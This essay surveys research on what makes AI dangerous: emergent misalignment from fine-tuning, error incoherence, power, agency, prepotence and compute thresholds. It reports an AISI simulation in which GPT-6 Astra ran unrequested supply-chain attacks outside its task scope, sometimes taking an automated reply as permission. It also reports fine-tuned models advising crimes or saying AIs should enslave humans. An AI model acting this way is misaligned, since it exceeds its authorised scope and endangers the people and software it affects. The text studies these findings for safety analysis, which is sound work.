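These arguments treat what a system can do and what it tends to do as separate. Experiments on language models can test whether they are. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, the assistant gave the user code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw.

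The researchers then asked the model about things other than code. Its answers sometimes included claims that AIs should enslave humans, or advice that could get somebody killed. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and about 6% on a larger set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The second control is especially informative because it kept the flawed code and changed only its apparent purpose. Training on insecure code seems to alter the model's character when the code looks like covert sabotage of the user, but not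 when it is written for a lesson.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same questions did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

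Wang and colleagues also found that using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers made it misaligned. Training on just 200 or so harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

Later replications give very different rates. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and the share of misaligned answers rose from under 5% to more than 40%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models became clearly misaligned after similar training, at a rate of 18%, give or take 8 points. The paper attributes this to ordinary conversations mixed into the training data. The studies used different questions and graders, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the effect evidently depends a lot on the details of training.

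In these models, the propensity for harm can increase without an increase in capability. Training on a few thousand examples of bad car advice makes a model more likely to suggest robbing a bank, but teaches it nothing about bank robbery, which it could already describe. The effect also appeared in the small OLMo model, so it doesn't require high intelligence.

It is less clear whether the models acquired anything like an unfriendly goal. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger with the bad training, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Amplifying it in the normal model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. This single pattern seems to control whether the model shows a bad character.

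Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In six open models, they measured how similar each test question was to the training data, using the model's internal activity before the harmful training. The more similar a question was, the more malicious the answer tended to be after training. The average rank correlation between distance from the training data and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the ranking perfectly. This pattern did not appear when the researchers told a normal model to play an evil character. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as computer code instead of advice, roughly halved the effect even though the content stayed the same.

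We would expect a system with a harmful goal to pursue it wherever it gets the chance. The behaviour that Li and colleagues describe is less consistent, and it fades as the subject moves away from what the model was taught. Answering a question is also very different from acting, so a model that says it would like to rule the world meets the first part of the definition of unfriendliness only if it also acts to bring that about and finds another way when the first one fails.

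### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A system that fails in the same direction every time may be pursuing the wrong goal. One that fails differently every time is probably not pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask which kind of failure to expect as models improve. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into two parts:

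error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The table illustrates this with four hypothetical heating systems, each meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. It gives the room's temperature on four days.

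| System | Temperatures | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 21, 25, 21, 25 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| D | 19, 23, 19, 23 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

A behaves as if it were set to 23 degrees, while B does not consistently tend toward any temperature. D has less than half of C's error but is more incoherent, because most of the bias is gone and the variance is unchanged. So a more incoherent system is not necessarily more erratic in absolute terms.

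Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Since this could simply be because hard questions tend to need more reasoning, the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

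On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

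Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, unfriendliness is a poor guide to the main danger. Accidents can still kill people. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed patients without having any goal, and an erratic agent with access to a power station could do a lot of damage with one bad command. But an agent that keeps losing track of what it is doing is unlikely to complete a long plan to take over anything.

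The experiments do not fully support this inference, however. All the tasks with a measurable bias have a known target, and Hägele and colleagues do not think their training objectives were badly specified. People who fear unfriendly AI are concerned with models trained on the wrong objective, and Hägele and colleagues also worry that in such models the resulting bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrink.

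The models tested in *The Hot Mess of AI* are also fairly old by now. Help Net Security reports that on AISI's hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra reached its objective in every completed run, using a median of 73 million tokens per run. This doesn't contradict the paper, which is about how models fail, but it shows that at least some current systems can keep to one objective through a very long series of actions.

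### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI had told the models to attack that network. A separate AISI study, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026), tested how often a model would, without being asked, carry out supply-chain attacks on projects outside the scope of its task. A supply-chain attack means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. The model's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

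GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the still older GPT-5.5 never did so, on a smaller set of tests. AISI then picked the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

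It is tempting to read the first two figures as proof that a more capable model is more inclined to attack. But they count completed attacks, and therefore measure *a* × *s*. Suppose that both models had tried to attack in 30% of runs, and that Sol had finished 21% of its attempts and Astra 97%. The rates would then be

0.30 × 0.21 ≈ 6.3%

0.30 × 0.97 ≈ 29%

and the whole difference would come from skill. This is probably not what happened, because AISI also says that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models. The completed attacks alone don't settle it.

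The effect of the clearer instructions is easier to interpret. A few plain sentences about scope cut the rate from 52% to 8%. Astra was equally capable in both sets of runs, so the fall must come mainly from a change in what it tried to do.

OpenAI reaches a different conclusion in its system card for Astra, which describes the new model as better aligned than Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results could be correct, because most coding tasks offer no opportunity for a supply-chain attack, while AISI looked for situations that resembled earlier incidents. A model's propensity to do harm may have to be measured separately for each kind of situation.

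It is also unclear what Astra thought it was doing. AISI names the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation, since a model that notices it is in a simulation may behave differently. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. That looks more like excessive zeal for an assigned task than hostility. Astra could still be unfriendly under the definition given earlier if an agent with the same zeal and enough power would harm people to finish its work.

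Three models from one company can't show whether propensity generally rises with capability. Astra and Sol differ in skill, but also in their training data and in how OpenAI rewarded them. A better test would be to train one design to several levels of ability on the same kind of data, give every version the same instructions, and count attempts as well as successes.

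## Would power, agency or autonomy be a better ground?

GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in that AISI test hurt nobody because every computer it reached was simulated. With the same intelligence and goals, it could have done real damage on the open internet, where it could have changed much more of the world. Several writers think the argument for AI risk should start from something like this power to change the world.

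### Power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would like to drop the word "intelligence" from the debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they split the idea into capability and power, define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", and argue that power is what matters. People today are biologically similar to people who lived before farming, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

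Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing. They describe a worry that growing capability brings AI systems more and more power until people lose control. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they look for ways to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining the power. Engineers already have many ways to do this. The principle of "least privilege" limits a program's access to what its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a program when it crosses a preset limit, and designers can make sure that a person can undo the program's actions.

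Write *g* for the chance that a capable system gains dangerous power, and *h* for the chance that it then uses that power against people. The chance of both is

*P* = *g* × *h*

If *g* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.2, *P* is 8%, and halving either number lowers it to 4%. The dispute is therefore about which number is easier to lower. One advantage of working on *g* is that a company can list the accounts and machines its agent can reach, whereas nobody can yet list a model's goals. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

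Critics reply that power depends on intelligence. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people developed their technology through intelligence. It accepts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but responds that powerful people hire clever ones. The essay concludes that intelligence is "necessary but not sufficient" for power, which also requires courage and goals. It adds that computers need no courage and that people will give them goals.

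Intelligence isn't strictly necessary for power. A contact mine can violently change its environment, and drug-resistant bacteria kill more than a million people a year. But it is hard to predict an AI system's power without considering its intelligence. If two agents can reach the same three accounts this morning, they have equal power, but by tonight the better planner may have found the password to a fourth. A list of accounts describes only their current power. Their power next week also depends on what each agent can work out for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this when they trace power back to capability. Power is more directly connected to harm than intelligence is, but intelligence is still relevant.

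They also deny that AI could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people with AI to help them. The LessWrong essay objects that this is true by construction, because every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the pair. For years a human and a chess computer together could beat the computer alone, but by around 2013 the human no longer improved the play. Someone who only passes on a machine's moves is part of a very strong team but doesn't control it.

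Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are easier to test. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On forecasting, the essay cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, but this is still a projection. On persuasion, it cites a study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent, though winning a debate is not the same as getting somebody to act against their own interests.

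They also exclude military AI, which is a larger gap in their case. They expect market forces to keep badly controlled AI out of important jobs, and point out that Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies, also did best commercially. Armies have other incentives. The US Army supplied the missiles for the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado, so the system did not need cunning to acquire them.

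### Autonomy and agency

A system is autonomous if it operates without human intervention at the moment of action, and the legal definitions of autonomous weapons depend on this criterion. Autonomy matters because a person who has to approve each action can stop the bad ones, whereas a mine explodes without anyone having the chance to stop it.

But a pacemaker is also autonomous, and it would be useless if a doctor had to approve every heartbeat. Human approval doesn't always help, either. A human crew approved the launch that destroyed the Tornado, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who have to approve every decision an AI makes may start approving them without scrutiny. Autonomy also depends on how people use a system. The same model can answer a single question or work unsupervised for hours. Operators can therefore change a system's autonomy quickly, which makes autonomy a good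 thing to control, but we can predict little about what a system will do from knowing that it is autonomous.

Agency is the ability to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal over several steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) compares AI with nuclear contamination to show why agency matters. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid the clean-up, as an agent with a harmful goal might. Carlsmith calls pathogens and computer viruses "a closer analogy" because they are built to spread, but says they too lack the relevant kind of agency.

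Agency is difficult to define without including too much. A forest fire tends to produce burnt forest from many different starting points, and it spreads around small obstacles. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that fires meet many proposed definitions of an agent. He excludes them by requiring that an agent use a model of the world to choose its actions. AlphaGo still meets that definition, because it looks ahead through possible moves to win. Someone who argues that agency alone makes a system dangerous has to explain why AlphaGo is harmless.

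### Several properties at once

Carlsmith can explain it, because the systems he worries about need three properties together:

1. *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy.
2. *Agentic planning*: it makes plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
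3. *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to represent what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or resisted being switched off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo plans but isn't strategically aware, because it models only the Go board. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan isn't necessarily a planner, since it may not be choosing its words to make the business succeed.

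Even systems with all three properties need not be dangerous. The properties appear only in the first of Carlsmith's six premises, which is that such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. His argument also requires that developers will have strong incentives to build them, that versions which never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build, and that some deployed systems will seek power in this way on a large scale. Finally, it requires that this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%, which implies a probability of about 8% for the other five given the first (0.05 ÷ 0.65). He raised the overall figure to more than 10% in 2022.

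He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he deliberately set his low enough to include some systems that would threaten nobody. He also thinks that muddled concepts of agency are among the most likely sources of error in the argument. His conditions exclude harmful systems that do not seek power, because he thinks their harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have". That limit is less reassuring if people have already given such a system a lot of power.

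Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, use "Property X" to name a similar cluster of agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness. They argue that AI could become very capable without becoming dangerous if it stayed low in Property X, just as a country can generate a lot of electricity without harming the climate if its power stations emit little carbon. Most of the benefits people hope for, such as new medicines and materials, should still be available. The losses would mainly be in work that needs great autonomy and long-term planning, including some military operations and fully automated science.

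They rated some well-known systems themselves. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, scored none or low, as did facial recognition and Tesla's driving software. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored low to medium. CICERO, Meta's system for playing the negotiation board game Diplomacy, scored medium because it plans strategically but only within the game. Gato, a DeepMind model that can play video games, caption images and move a robot arm, was the only one they rated high.

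Gato is an awkward example for Matteucci and colleagues because it was a small model, mediocre at many of its tasks, and nobody had reason to fear it. They call Property X "intrinsically dangerous", but they also say that the serious danger arises when it is combined with high capability. By their own account, then, Property X contributes to the serious danger but isn't sufficient for it.

There is also no agreed way to measure it. Matteucci and colleagues expect experts to give similar ratings, but they publish only their own. Asking twenty experts to rate the same systems independently would test this.

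Matteucci and colleagues leave out systems that score low on Property X, even hazardous ones. Facial recognition would still score none or low even if somebody used it to pick targets for an armed drone. This makes sense in a paper about what makes an AI system dangerous in itself, apart from who uses it and where. But it means a low rating does not show that a system is safe.

### Defining a system by what it would do to the world

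If we cannot say in advance which abilities will be dangerous, we could define the systems of concern by their effects. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed that it should stop.

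Critch and Krueger avoid the word "superintelligence" because a system could be prepotent without being better than people at nearly everything. It could outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources, or copy itself and use up resources faster than people can respond. They compare a system that copies itself in this way to a virus that kills a much larger organism. The virus only has to get past the immune system, and doesn't have to be more intelligent than its host.

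Prepotence does not include harm. Critch and Krueger argue for the harm separately, from how little change humans can tolerate. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperatures within a narrow range, while machines can already work on the seabed and on Mars. Suppose that an unstoppable change to the planet could upset any of 20 such conditions, each with a probability of only 5%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that it upsets at least one is

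1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Real conditions are not independent, and engineers who kept human survival in mind could make each probability much smaller. Still, the calculation shows how a catastrophe can be likely even if each way it could happen is unlikely.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system *misaligned* if humanity could not survive its deployment, so "misaligned prepotent AI is dangerous" is true by definition and doesn't explain the danger. The explanation comes from how a system could become prepotent and from the argument about human survival.

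Prepotence is also hard to recognise before it is too late, and Critch and Krueger list the failure to recognise it among the ways a catastrophe could begin. Prepotence requires that nobody could stop the system even if everyone agreed to, which leaves out some serious cases. People might be able to stop a technology by acting together but never agree to do it. Critch and Krueger allow for this with a separate category, "extinctive" AI, which leads to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point, but they say little more about it.

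### An equation without numbers

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October, bring most of these ideas together. They argue that cognitive ability does not automatically bring power, and they write a system's effective power as

*P*_effective = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *c* stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for the resources the system can use, such as money, data and computers, and *d* for the authority people have delegated to it. *k* stands for coordination, which covers both deliberate cooperation between systems and connections that spread one system's error to others. *η* stands for the surroundings, including institutions and safeguards.

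It is useful to keep these factors apart because, for instance, authority is different from access. An agent may have permission only to recommend payments but hold a password that lets it make them. An agent with no access at all may still get payments made because a tired manager approves whatever it recommends. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe how an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off but lose the practical ability. If a hospital lets AI schedule all its operations, it may find after a few years that none of its staff can do the job by hand, and the AI would have gained power without planning anything.

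But Sienicki and Sienicki do not say what *F* is. They say that they have not calibrated the expression, that a system need not have every factor, and that increasing one does not always increase the risk. Without *F*, we can't use the expression to rank two systems, such as one that scores 9 for capability and 1 for authority and another that scores 4 for each.

| | Capability | Authority | Sum | Product |
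|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| System B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If the factors are added, A is more powerful, and if they are multiplied, B is. The expression is best treated as a checklist, which an investigator can use to remember to ask about authority and surroundings, but not to show that somebody's answer is wrong.

### Five cases

The next table applies each proposed ground, along with intelligence and unfriendliness, to five cases. The sensing weapon is the Harpy, the drone that searches for radars, and the pathogen is a drug-resistant bacterium. "Yes" means someone arguing from that ground would call the thing dangerous.

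| Ground | Contact mine | Harpy | Bacterium | Go program | Tool-using AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Common-sense verdict* | *Dangerous* | *Dangerous* | *Dangerous* | *Harmless* | *Depends on tools and task* |
| Intelligence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unfriendliness | No | Arguably | No | Disputed | Depends on its goal |
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on supervision |
| Agency | No | Barely | No | Yes | Yes |
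| Power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on access |
| Carlsmith's three properties | No | No | No | No | Yes, if capable enough |
| Property X | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium or high |
| Prepotence | No | No | No | No | Only if unstoppable |
| Effective power | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Some entries are open to argument. Intelligence here has its working definition, so a program that can only play Go does not count as intelligent. The Go program's entry for unfriendliness is "disputed" because it depends on how strong instrumental convergence is. The Property X ratings are extrapolated from the ratings Matteucci and colleagues gave other systems.

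Power is the only ground that agrees with common sense in every column. Autonomy fails only on the Go program, which needs nobody's approval to choose a move. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, a sixth case, is a problem for both grounds. A computer closes its two 210-metre-long gates without human approval when it predicts a dangerous storm surge. The barrier is autonomous and has great power over its environment, but people build houses behind it because it makes them safer.

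A defender of power could answer that the power to do harm is what matters. This narrower sense of power rightly counts the flood barrier as mostly harmless, though its gates could crush a boat. But saying that a thing is dangerous because it has the power to do harm explains almost nothing, since the danger is already in the definition. The wider sense of power is more informative, but it wrongly counts the barrier as dangerous.

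Other grounds have a similar problem, because their definitions already refer to harm or danger. One half of the definition of unfriendliness is that an agent with the system's goal and enough power would seriously harm people. Matteucci and colleagues first introduce Property X as whatever makes an advanced AI system dangerous, then specify it as agency, planning and strategic awareness. The second version is the useful one, because one could look for those features in a system that has never hurt anybody.

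A ground that fits every dangerous thing will be close to a synonym for danger, because the cases are so different. A mine does harm through its explosive, and bacteria through reproduction. About all they share is that they can hurt people who can't easily protect themselves, which is roughly what "dangerous" means.

Carlsmith, Matteucci and colleagues, and Critch and Krueger want to know which AI systems could escape human control. They aren't trying to cover mines, so the first three columns of the table don't count against them. The other two columns are too few to decide between Carlsmith's properties and intelligence alone. A better test would compare two equally intelligent systems, one that answers a single question and stops, and one that pursues a goal for weeks. Carlsmith's account distinguishes between them, while an argument from intelligence alone does not.

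### Compute as a stand-in

A regulator with thousands of models cannot examine each one for strategic awareness. Matteucci and colleagues expect such examinations to be intrusive and costly, and suggest reserving them for models that show more visible signs of high capability. These signs include the computing power used in training, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of data and the energy consumed. The researchers cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose few inspectors cover many nuclear sites through random sampling and remote monitoring.

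The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with each other and does not measure harm, so a model could leave the group without changing if its competitors improved.

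The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters would raise that to 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many users it has. So the Act starts with compute but also considers several of the other grounds. It does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, such as the Harpy.

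Regulators use training compute as a proxy for risk because developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. It is also a single number that accountants can check against electricity bills and hardware records. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, but it can't change how much compute was used to train it.

A compute threshold can save a regulator money by reducing the number of models it examines. Suppose companies release 500 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and a thorough examination costs €2 million. Examining all of them would cost €1 billion. If the threshold picks out 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones, examining those would cost €40 million, but one dangerous model would be missed. Whether the saving justifies that risk depends on what the missed model could do. The Mine Ban Treaty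 treats land as mined on suspicion alone, which leads to many false alarms but fewer missed mines.

More training compute generally makes a model more capable, so a limit on compute would limit capability to some extent. But this relation weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that first took 10^25 operations would take only about 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss it. Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model gets to work on a task after training, and the models in AISI's simulated network got further when they could use more tokens. And a company may stop training just below the threshold to avoid the extra duties.

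The number is partly a convention. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Developers' safety policies come closer to the cause of the harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names three areas to test: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published policies with capability thresholds.

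These thresholds don't require anyone to define intelligence. They also avoid a problem with the EU's definition, since a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a better model appears. But each threshold covers only one kind of danger, which someone has to anticipate. A company that sets its own thresholds can also rewrite them.

If a model breaks into a network in a test, it clearly can do so, but if it fails, the testers may only have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Testers therefore often switch off a model's safeguards and give it ample resources to find out the most it could do.

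A capability is still only part of the cause. AISI's clearer instructions made Astra attack far less often without changing its skill, so a threshold based only on capability would have put it in the same category under either set of instructions. It is reasonable to accept this because a criminal can write different instructions and a thief who copies the model can retrain it, so its good behaviour in one company's tests may not last. It is much harder to add a skill the model lacks.
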